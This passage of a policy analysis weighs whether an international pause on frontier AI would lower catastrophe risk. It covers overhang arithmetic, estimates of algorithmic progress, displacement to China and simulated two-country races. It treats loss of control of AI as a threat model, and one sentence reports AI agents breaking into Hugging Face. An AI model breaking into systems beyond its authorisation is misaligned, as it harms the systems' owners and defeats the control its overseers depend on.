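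Soares praises *AI 2040* as the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that Plan A would work as written. His reason, which Zvi quotes, is that people who work with AI systems on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion would be that modern methods can't safely produce superintelligence and that developers should back off, but he expects them to continue. He allows that an especially competent and lucky humanity might notice the warning signs under Plan A and switch to Plan S, the full shutdown, which he thinks "has a shot".

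In this argument, a global halt lowers risk mainly because nobody builds superintelligence while it holds, so avoiding the catastrophe doesn't require solving alignment. MIRI's case therefore depends less on how fast research advances and much more on how long governments can maintain the halt. MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its proposed treaty would create an international body able to change the rules, and its supporters hope that humanity could return to the problem after much more preparation, perhaps with people whose intelligence has been enhanced.

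*AI 2040* expresses sympathy for a shutdown but doesn't recommend it. According to Zvi, its position is that a shutdown would probably be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Supporters of Plan A have run wargames of long halts and found that the agreement often breaks down. They also think AI systems somewhat more capable than today's could do important safety work while remaining under human control. Advocates of a shutdown answer that an AI able to do the hardest parts of that work would already be too dangerous to trust.

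Wargames can reveal ways for an agreement to fail, but they can't provide a reliable failure rate for a treaty that has never existed. Soares's prediction that researchers would converge on wrong answers about superintelligence is also untested. He expects a careful approach to end in disaster, so anyone he convinces should prefer even a fragile halt. People who think the careful approach has a good chance of working have more to lose if a long halt collapses. Lifland can accept either course, and he names both Plan A and MIRI's proposal as examples of the international slowdown he would like the United States to negotiate.

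### Estimates with and without a slowdown

Numerical estimates could make these disagreements easier to compare, but most published ones, including all those below, cover only a world without a new slowdown. Qubit reports that the members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that misaligned AI causes human extinction at between 10% and 30%. It adds that this range is not extreme among AI safety researchers, though the wider scientific community is far from a consensus. Kokotajlo separately considers loss of control more likely than not under present race conditions. Both can be true, since people might lose control of AI and survive. According to The Indian Express, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September put the probability that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%.

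A set of plans that differ in how much they slow AI looks like a better source. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote a post in October 2025 that sorted plans for misalignment risk from A to D by the political will and lead time available. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters and adds S:

- **Plan A:** the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.
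- **Plan B:** the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time.
- **Plan C:** the leading developer spends its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** developers race to superintelligence.
- **Plan S:** governments shut frontier development down.

The difference in estimated risk between Plans A and D reflects more than the effect of slowing down. Plan A also involves making AI research public, allowing dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders, auditing data centres and threatening to destroy computing power. Each of these could raise or lower risk without any delay. Greenblatt says that verification and very strong transparency, the core of the plan, would "go pretty far" even if governments carried out the rest badly, so part of any reduction he expects comes from something other than delay.

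Delay and safety effort can also strengthen each other, as in this invented example:

| | Little safety effort | Great safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 40% | 30% |
| Ten-year slowdown | 34% | 10% |

Going from full speed with little effort to a slowdown with great effort reduces the risk by 30 points. The slowdown alone reduces it by 6 points if effort is low and by 20 if effort is high, so its effect depends on what else people do.

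The comparison is also complicated by the circumstances that produce political will. Governments that adopt Plan A might do so because AI already looks dangerous, or they might be unusually competent and would have handled AI better under any plan. To isolate the effect of a pause, a forecaster would have to hold these differences constant.

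## Whether accumulated hardware and algorithms would cancel the delay

A pause in training doesn't by itself stop factories from making AI chips, data centres from installing them, or researchers from finding ways to get a better model out of a training run of the same size. When the pause ends, developers might use the added chips and better methods all at once and reach the capabilities they would have had without the pause. Critics of a pause, including Nora Belrose in the 2023 debate, fear that this jump would give the world less warning than steady progress.

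Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, sets out the hardware argument with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, creating a stock of unused computing power usually called a hardware overhang. When the ban ends, developers can train with far more computing power than before, so capabilities grow extremely fast, perhaps in a single leap, until they return to their earlier trend. Safety researchers get less time with each generation of models, and society gets less time to adapt.

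The algorithmic argument applies even if the number of chips stays fixed. Under a cap on training compute, researchers can still improve a model's design, its training data and the training procedure. These improvements let runs of the permitted size produce increasingly capable models, even if the cap never changes. If the pause forbids frontier training instead, the unused improvements accumulate as an algorithmic overhang, which developers apply to the first large runs after the pause.

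AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term "hardware overhang" in an older sense, to mean a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. A pause could create this situation too. Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so a developer with a larger stock of chips after a pause could run more copies of a powerful model as soon as it finished training.

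### A cancelled delay is not yet a backfire

The overhang argument claims that a pause produces no lasting delay and that rapid growth afterwards is more dangerous than gradual growth would have been. If only the first claim is true, the pause may achieve little, but it doesn't raise the risk, and it could even lower it if people used the time well. If the second claim is true, a pause could backfire even if it delayed dangerous systems by six months, provided the rapid growth afterwards were harmful enough.

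The second claim is hard to test. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman frames it as whether two years of gradual progress would be better than two years of no progress followed by the same amount all at once. With gradual progress, people spend the two years working with a series of improving systems. With a sudden jump, they spend that time preparing with the old systems and then meet all the new ones together.

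Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have powerful models to study and it is clearer what dangerous AI looks like. But some preparations, such as building secure data centres or negotiating inspections, depend less on having the latest model. Someone who thinks those matter most could prefer the sudden path even if it gives no lasting delay.

In Gan's model of two rival countries, a pause can lower risk despite a hardware overhang. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so development resumes faster than it stopped. If the country that is behind secretly broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but only 5.7 months if it broke the pause two years in. Yet a 24-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability of global catastrophe from 80% to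 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes, and from 99% to 79% if each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

These reductions result partly from two of Gan's assumptions. The first is that safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month, however weak the available models are. The second is that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how much capability it adds and how much safety knowledge exists by then, but not on how quickly the capability arrives. A fast jump even has an advantage in the model, because developers spend fewer months at each dangerous level. Gan's results therefore show that accumulated hardware needn't make a pause backfire, but they don't show whether a fast jump is especially dangerous, because Gan assumes it isn't.

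### A one-year pause in numbers

Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. In a hypothetical example, the compute in the largest training runs grows 5x in a normal year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. A pause then stops all frontier training for 12 months. Afterwards, developers immediately use whatever hardware and algorithms have accumulated, and growth returns to its normal rate.

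Let G be the normal growth in effective compute over the length of the pause, and J the growth that accumulates during it. Then

lasting delay = length of the pause × (1 − ln J / ln G)

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds monthly. At 15x a year, effective compute grows by about 25% each month, and the formula gives how many months of this growth would equal the jump.

| What accumulates during the pause | Compute | Algorithms | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
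|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the normal rate | 5x | 3x | 15x | None |
| Chips only | 5x | 1x | 5x | 4.9 months |
| Algorithms only | 1x | 3x | 3x | 7.1 months |
| Both, more slowly | 2.24x | 1.5x | 3.4x | 6.6 months |
| Neither | 1x | 1x | None | 12 months |

If chips and algorithms both advance at the normal rate during the pause, a 15x jump follows when it ends and no delay remains. In the fourth row, the pause cuts the growth in compute to about 2.2x (the square root of 5) and the growth in algorithms to 1.5x, so the jump is about 3.4x. That equals 5.4 months of normal progress, leaving a lasting delay of 6.6 months.

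The jump in capabilities when a pause ends, measured in months of normal progress, and the lasting delay always add up to the length of the pause. A critic who expects a very large jump must therefore expect a shorter delay than a supporter who expects a small jump. If a pause produces both some delay and some acceleration, its effect on risk depends on which matters more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If accumulated hardware and algorithms completely cancelled the delay from a one-year pause, capabilities would rise by about that much in a single step.

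The calculation assumes that developers can use all the accumulated hardware and algorithms as soon as the pause ends, so it probably underestimates the delay. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been, as the calculation assumes. In the other, they resume at the old rate, and a one-year pause sets them back a full year. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between. A training run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if the developer has already learned from one of 10²⁷, and a pause prevents that practice. It also interrupts the cycle in which better models bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and tools for further research.

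### Whether chips would keep accumulating

The hardware argument assumes that companies would keep buying chips while they couldn't train frontier models. Heninger doubts this because AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. A pause would reduce demand, giving chipmakers less reason to improve their products.

How quickly investment would respond to a pause depends partly on construction times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a significant upgrade to a chip factory at about two years and the largest data centres at several years. Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. During a one-year pause, many companies would be completing projects they had already paid for, so the stock of chips would probably keep growing at close to its planned rate. In a longer pause, cancelled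 orders would begin to slow this growth.

During a pause, companies could still sell access to existing models, and the revenue could justify buying more chips. Serving customers would also occupy many of the chips, leaving fewer idle when the pause ended. In Gan's scenario, for example, a leading developer devotes 45% of its computing power to customers even when it is developing at full speed. But a company that expected a large advantage from being first could switch those chips to training. Deployment could therefore enlarge the overhang while making it more expensive to use, and it would limit the jump only if companies were unwilling to give up the revenue.

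The company pauses of 2026 were too brief or partial to show what investors would do in a year without frontier training. Other technologies offer an indirect test. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, an important input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match he found was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even then the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

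Two other candidates, optical cables and particle accelerators, also had slow periods followed by fast ones. But their pace changed because old designs reached their limits and better ones replaced them, so they are weak evidence about a pause that governments impose. A reader suggested the naval treaties between the world wars, after which the United States built warships quickly. Heninger followed this up and found tonnage data that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He didn't trust the data, which seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places, and he thought the size of a navy depended mostly on the international situation.

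Heninger concludes from this search that a hardware overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation. He thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The search is useful evidence against assuming that technologies always catch up, but few of the technologies in it had been stopped by outside forces while their main input improved. As one AI Impacts reader objected, most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, but the bottleneck for AI may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Land speed records also differ from AI because hardly anyone had a strategic reason to catch up.

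### How a cap erodes

Suppose an international rule limits every training run to 10²⁵ operations, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a permitted run would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations when the rule began. After five years, it would produce one that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁷. To hold capabilities constant, regulators would have to cut the cap to a third of its value every year, reaching about 4 × 10²² operations after five years.

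A compute cap still slows progress even as better algorithms erode it. In the one-year example, algorithms contribute 3x of the total 15x, so a cap that stopped all growth in training compute would leave progress at about 41% of its normal speed on a log scale. Developers would use the algorithmic gains as they arrived, so only the accumulated chips would cause a jump when the cap ended. A complete halt to frontier training would delay progress more while it lasted, but the algorithmic gains would accumulate too and add to the jump.

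The greater problem is enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines algorithmic gains of about 3x a year with a 1.3x annual improvement in the computing power that a dollar buys. Together, these cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $1.7 million in three years. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power to catch everyone who could afford to train such a model. Stein-Perlman notes that monitoring all training runs above 10²⁶ operations is much easier than monitoring all runs above 10²⁰.

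### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher, but they don't all measure the same thing.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper asks how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of a given capability at the frontier. They assume that

C = k ln F + b

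where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. The number k describes how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute and the same methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was k = 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

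That estimate ranges from 1x to 50x, mostly because the three families give very different values of k. The same method implies that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the actual rate of 0.55. A one-year freeze in training compute would therefore leave a lasting delay of about 5.5 months. But the 0.3 figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the delay could be anywhere from one month to almost ten.

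MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of its technical governance team, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a broad index of benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate the rate of decline. The median rate was 16x a year, and a weighted average was 57x. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

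The catch-up rate can be much higher because later developers can learn from the first model. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, or use the larger model to write training data. They also know that the goal is achievable. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate because the compute counted for their final training run leaves out what was used to make the larger model. Scher includes them because developers will use existing models to train new ones.

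Both methods rely on little data. Scher objects that Ho and colleagues derive k from only 12 models. His own trend lines range from about 2x to 30,000x a year, and a few unusual models can change them greatly. For instance, xAI set a record with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released a model in the same score band that had used far less compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve that much in a week.

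Rohin Shah, a co-author of Ho and colleagues' paper, raised further objections to the catch-up figure. He argued that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that models that reason at length move some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. He and Scher disagreed much less when they both forecast how much less compute it would take to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's about a 13-fold one.

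Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion newsletter from 2026, reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This includes gains in post-training. The last column below shows how long each rate would take to bring a capability within a compute cap if the capability needs 100 times as much compute as the cap allows when the cap begins.

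| Source | What the rate measures | Best estimate per year | Range | Years to close a 100x gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distillation | 6x | 1x to 50x | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10x | 2x to 50x | 2.0 |
| Scher | Matching a capability someone has already reached | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.5 |

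Which rate matters for a pause depends on the capability. If a cap is below the compute used for existing frontier models, the catch-up rate describes how soon developers could reproduce those models under it, which matters for limiting who gets dangerous abilities. For capabilities nobody has reached, the frontier rate is the better guide. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that distillation can't take a developer beyond the best model available to learn from, so using 20x or 60x a year to predict the leap after a pause would probably exaggerate it.

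Models are also becoming more efficient to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates of this improvement into a rate of about 2.5x a year. Its primary estimate is a 3.2x yearly reduction in the computing power a model uses to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. These gains matter for overhang in its older sense because they let a developer run more copies of a model on the same chips.

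### Whether algorithms can improve without large experiments

These estimates cover a period when developers were also using more compute every year. If better algorithms depend on larger training runs, a pause would slow both.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by estimating how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if governments had limited developers to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Peter Barnett, Scher's co-author on MIRI's research agenda, concludes that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

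Counting innovations can mislead because a few may account for most of the gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that work at any scale from those that need a lot of compute to be useful. It finds that progress could continue even if computing power were frozen, but that the compute-dependent advances tend to bring larger gains. Its experiments used only small models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM at different sizes. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the advantage grows with scale, a developer who only trains larger transformers appears to be making algorithmic progress when measured against the LSTM. They estimate that most of the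 efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose advantage grows with scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The conclusion rests on a long extrapolation, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations to a scale of 10²³. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which Epoch AI's newsletter describes as a major source of progress. According to the newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does.

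If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap on training compute would erode more slowly than 3x a year, because part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop when training runs stopped growing. But the jump at the end might be no smaller. Much of the 3x credited to algorithms in a normal year would really come from the 5x growth in compute, so developers could recover it by using the chips that had accumulated. In the one-year example, the "chips only" row would then have a jump closer to 15x and a lasting delay closer to zero. A pause would have to limit chips to avoid this, and limiting research would matter less.

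Small experiments can also mislead researchers about what will work in large models. Epoch AI's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. After a year without large runs, developers might have a long list of promising methods and not know which to trust. Testing them would take time, which would make the jump in capabilities after the pause more gradual.

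AI systems that do research themselves could weaken these limits. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if automated research can keep accelerating software progress without additional hardware, hardware constraints won't prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Such systems could erode a cap on training compute far faster than 3x a year. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that a shortage of compute would probably prevent such extreme acceleration, but doesn't rule it out. The more research AI systems can already do when a pause begins, the less protection a cap on training runs alone would provide.

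### Limiting the chips, the research or the ending

A pause could also limit chips and research. If governments restricted the production or sale of AI chips, less hardware would accumulate. In the one-year example, stopping the growth in chips reduces the jump from 15x to 3x and leaves a lasting delay of 7.1 months. Stein-Perlman thinks the claim that slowing AI always creates an overhang is far too strong, because some ways of slowing it, such as raising the price of compute or slowing the spread of ideas, don't leave developers with unused capacity.

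Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would rely partly on controls on specialised chips, and would cover the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development. It has no fixed end date after which everyone could suddenly resume, and would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could continue without catastrophe, which could take decades. But they list as research questions how to use chip controls for a long moratorium, how to protect algorithmic secrets, and what other means of control exist. Their proposal therefore shows that a halt could address the causes of an overhang, but doesn't show that governments know how to do this yet.

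Chip controls would be expensive because they would also restrict the ordinary use of existing models. Limits on research could be even harder to enforce. An inspector can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but Barnett's results suggest that much useful research needs only eight. A ban on research at that scale would have to cover university laboratories and private offices, and it could stop safety research that uses the same methods.

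Governments could also control how the pause ends. Suppose a one-year cap has left developers with enough chips to train at 5x the permitted scale. Regulators could let the cap rise 10x a year, twice the normal growth in training compute, instead of removing it. Developers would take about 2.3 years to return to their original trend, and evaluators could examine the models at each stage. The delay would still eventually disappear, but nobody would make the jump in one step. For this reason, Stein-Perlman suggests either a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs, instead of a ceiling that ends abruptly.

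Heninger adds that governments seldom remove a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar conference the following year, and some researchers could resume their work, but under more rules than before.

A planned ending helps only if the pause lasts that long. A court could strike down the law behind the pause, or a government could abandon the pause after a surprising advance abroad. If a treaty collapsed because one country had cheated, the others would have a strong reason to start using all their chips immediately. A gradually rising ceiling on computing power would give little protection in that case, whereas limits on chip production would still leave every country with less hardware to race with.

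## Whether development would move to less careful actors

A pause stops only the developers that obey it. Displacement is the movement of AI development from those developers to others that carry on. Critics who worry about displacement think a pause could backfire because someone less careful would reach dangerous capabilities first. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some capable developers would be outside the pause or would ignore it.
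2. They could use the opening to gain ground.
3. They are less careful than the developers that stop.
4. The danger they add outweighs the care that the pause buys.

The first three premises can be true while the fourth is false. A careless developer might gain several months and still finish second, or it might take the lead only after the pause has made the former leader much safer. The plausibility of the premises also depends on who the other developers are.

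### Companies, open-weight models and researchers

If one company pauses alone, its domestic rivals are the most likely to benefit, because they already have similar chips, staff and customers. The typical guess in Kokotajlo's informal poll was that the leading company would be about three months ahead when it automated its research. A company with that lead would probably lose it by pausing for six months. Whether this raises the risk depends on how careful its rivals are. Leading companies aren't necessarily careful, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, one of the leaders.

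A national rule would prevent this kind of displacement by stopping all the companies at once. Companies could also agree among themselves, but Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

Open-weight models raise a different problem because their weights are public. Anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards or train it further, and no one could recall those copies during a pause. If frontier training stopped, open-weight models would gradually catch up, and abilities that only a few companies had controlled would become available to everyone.

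A pause wouldn't bring forward the date when open models catch up. It might postpone it, because many developers improve their models by distilling stronger ones, and no stronger ones would appear during a pause. The added danger is that defenders might not have a newer generation of closed models by the time the open ones caught up, as they would without a pause. Moving far beyond the frontier would still take a great deal of computing power, so open weights alone wouldn't be enough.

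Researchers can move too. An engineer who leaves a paused company for one that is still training brings knowledge of unpublished methods and of what has already failed, which is often just as useful. The people most worried about AI might be the most willing to stay and do safety work, in which case those who left would be less cautious on average. Researchers can't take a data centre with them, so they would speed up a rival that has plenty of chips but lacks ideas much more than one that lacks chips. Few people would change countries over a six-month halt, but more might if the halt had no end date.

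### How far behind Chinese developers are

Most of the argument about displacement concerns China. AI Futures Project put the American lead in raw capabilities at about 4 to 8 months in August 2026. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and there would be less and less left to copy.

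In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan derives the connection between these two numbers. Let G be the capability gap, a the progress that the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. While both sides advance at the same speed, the lead in months is G / (a + δG). If the leader then stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

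months. T is longer than the original lead because copying slows down as the gap closes. For a six-month lead to last twelve months after a halt, copying must account for about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. The figure is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Someone who thinks Chinese companies make most of their progress through original research should therefore expect them to catch up much sooner than a year.

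Other evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese models lag modestly behind American ones. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April that the top Chinese models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so these estimates also roughly indicate how far open-weight models lag.

The gap in hardware is much wider. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will supply only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the small gap between models to chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. Chip production is therefore a poor measure of the computing power Chinese companies can use for training today. But if Anthropic is right about the causes,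 those companies would have trouble advancing far beyond today's leading models if the developers of those models paused.

China might also not be trying to take the lead. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers don't aim for artificial general intelligence and want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for industry, medicine and government. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production and accepts somewhat weaker models in the meantime. A government with this plan would have less reason to take advantage of a rival's pause. But officials can change their plans when a rival stops, and some companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence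 in 2025, with more than $53 billion in investment.

AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might steal superhuman AI right after an American company builds it. If so, racing preserves much less of a lead than it appears to. A company that slowed its training while rapidly improving its security could end up with a larger lead over China when it mattered.

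### What the governments and Amodei say

Amodei accepts the second and third premises where China is concerned. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) quotes his warning of "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead in AI. He wants to slow down without losing the lead, so according to The Indian Express he would combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would leave China outside the slowdown but make it harder for China to take advantage of it. Anthropic similarly argues in its 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage. The policy would also suit Anthropic's business, since it competes with Chinese companies.

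President Trump rejects the slowdown. TechRadar reports that he argued it would let China catch up quickly and said "whoever wins AI, wins". His argument is about who will have power. It would bear on the probability of catastrophe only if he also thought a Chinese lead made an AI catastrophe more likely, but he has dismissed fears of catastrophe as being about things that won't happen.

The Chinese government has not offered to stop either. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered the American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". However, TimesLIVE reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. His concern is what others might do with AI, which gives China a reason to want American restraint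 but also a reason to build its own models faster.

There is little evidence on whether Chinese developers are less careful. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairperson, said Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies report, and argued that they should keep developing more powerful models. This fits the third premise, since people who haven't seen a danger may not prepare for it, but it also suggests that Chinese developers would become more cautious as they caught up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why Americans should expect to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make every other source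 of national strength irrelevant.

People who warn about a Chinese lead may fear that Chinese developers might be more likely to lose control of AI, or that they might keep control of it and give an authoritarian government lasting dominance. The second outcome affects D only for someone who counts it as a catastrophe.

### How much of its lead a careful developer can lose

An invented example shows what the fourth premise requires. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% if a careful leader reaches dangerous capabilities first and 20% if a rival does. Without a pause, the leader has an 80% chance of being first, so the total risk is

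0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

A pause would cut the leader's own risk to 6%, but the rival might overtake it. If q is the leader's chance of being first after pausing, the total risk becomes

q × 6% + (1 − q) × 20% = 20% − 14% × q

This is less than 12% only if q is greater than 8/14, or about 57%. The leader's chance of being first can therefore fall by up to 23 percentage points before the pause raises the total risk. If its chance falls to 70%, the total risk is 10.2% and D is −1.8 points. If it falls to 50%, the total risk is 13% and D is +1 point.

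The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Total risk without a pause | Chance of being first that the leader must keep |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12% | 57% |
| The rival's risk is 40% | 16% | 71% |
| The rival's risk is 10%, the same as the leader's | 10% | Any |
| The pause cuts the leader's risk only to 9% | 12% | 73% |
| The rival adopts some of the leader's safety methods during the pause, and its risk falls to 15% | 12% | 33% |

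Someone who counts lasting authoritarian rule as a catastrophe might use the row where the rival's risk is 40%, while someone who thinks every company is equally reckless would use the row where the two risks are the same. The last row shows that a careful leader that falls behind can still lower the total risk if it publishes its safety research and the rival uses it.

The example also assumes that only the first developer's AI matters, which would be true if that developer used its AI to stop the others. If both eventually build dangerous systems, and either could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% without a pause and 1 − 0.94 × 0.8 = 24.8% with one. The order in which they finish doesn't change these figures, so losing the lead adds no risk, although most of the original risk remains even with a pause.

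### A month-by-month model of two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* replaces these fixed probabilities with a simulation. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. The follower, six months behind, would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Gan's other main assumptions are:

- Developing alone at full speed, the leader has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Half of the danger comes from having powerful models in use and half from training stronger ones.
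- Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only about three months at full speed.
- A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.
- The follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.
- The follower's effort doesn't respond to what the leader does, unless a treaty makes both stop.

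The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe if the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. Safety research continues during every pause. The last column repeats the calculation for a slower takeoff, in which the leader needs 36 months at full speed.

| What the countries do | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Only the leader pauses, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
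| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

In the first column, a unilateral pause lowers the risk by 51 points, almost as much as a 12-month pause by both countries, which leaves it at 27%. The unilateral pause causes little displacement because the follower depends so much on copying. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The follower therefore catches up just as the leader resumes, and the leader still finishes first. If the leader paused any longer, the follower would overtake it.

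Displacement becomes important under some of the domestic rules that Gan simulates. In a race at full speed, the follower's AI accounts for 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk. Under a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk, which delays the leader late in the race, the follower's AI accounts for 47 of 97 points. In the model, a delay can therefore raise or lower total risk, depending on when it comes.

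Every pause in the table is less effective if takeoff is slower. The race itself becomes slightly more dangerous, and the risk with 36 months of mutual restraint is 10% instead of 2%. The best time for the leader to pause alone also shifts from the beginning to about month 15.

All these probabilities follow from parameters that Gan chose. AI Futures Project had offered the 75% only "for the sake of example". The same example supposed that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause by a single developer, with no growth in computing power, would also cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Because the model assumes that a year's pause by one careful developer removes nearly half of that developer's risk, it provides no evidence that the benefit exists, though it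 can show how a rival changes it.

The starting risk matters just as much. If the leader's own risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk instead of 80%, so a pause can remove far less risk.

The assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both also matters. If each country remains dangerous until it finishes, the leader's solo pause lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%. Much of the remaining risk comes from the follower's poor safety. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, the solo pause would lower the risk from 94% to 62%. If it instead kept its slower program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the pause would lower the risk from 94% to 47%.

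Gan also tests ways to make the lead last longer. If the follower copies the leader half as fast, for instance because of better security, the longest safe solo pause grows from 12 to about 15 months and the risk falls from 29% to 18%. This supports Amodei's view that protecting American models would make a slowdown safer, if a follower does depend on copying this much.

### Whether an agreement would remove the first premise

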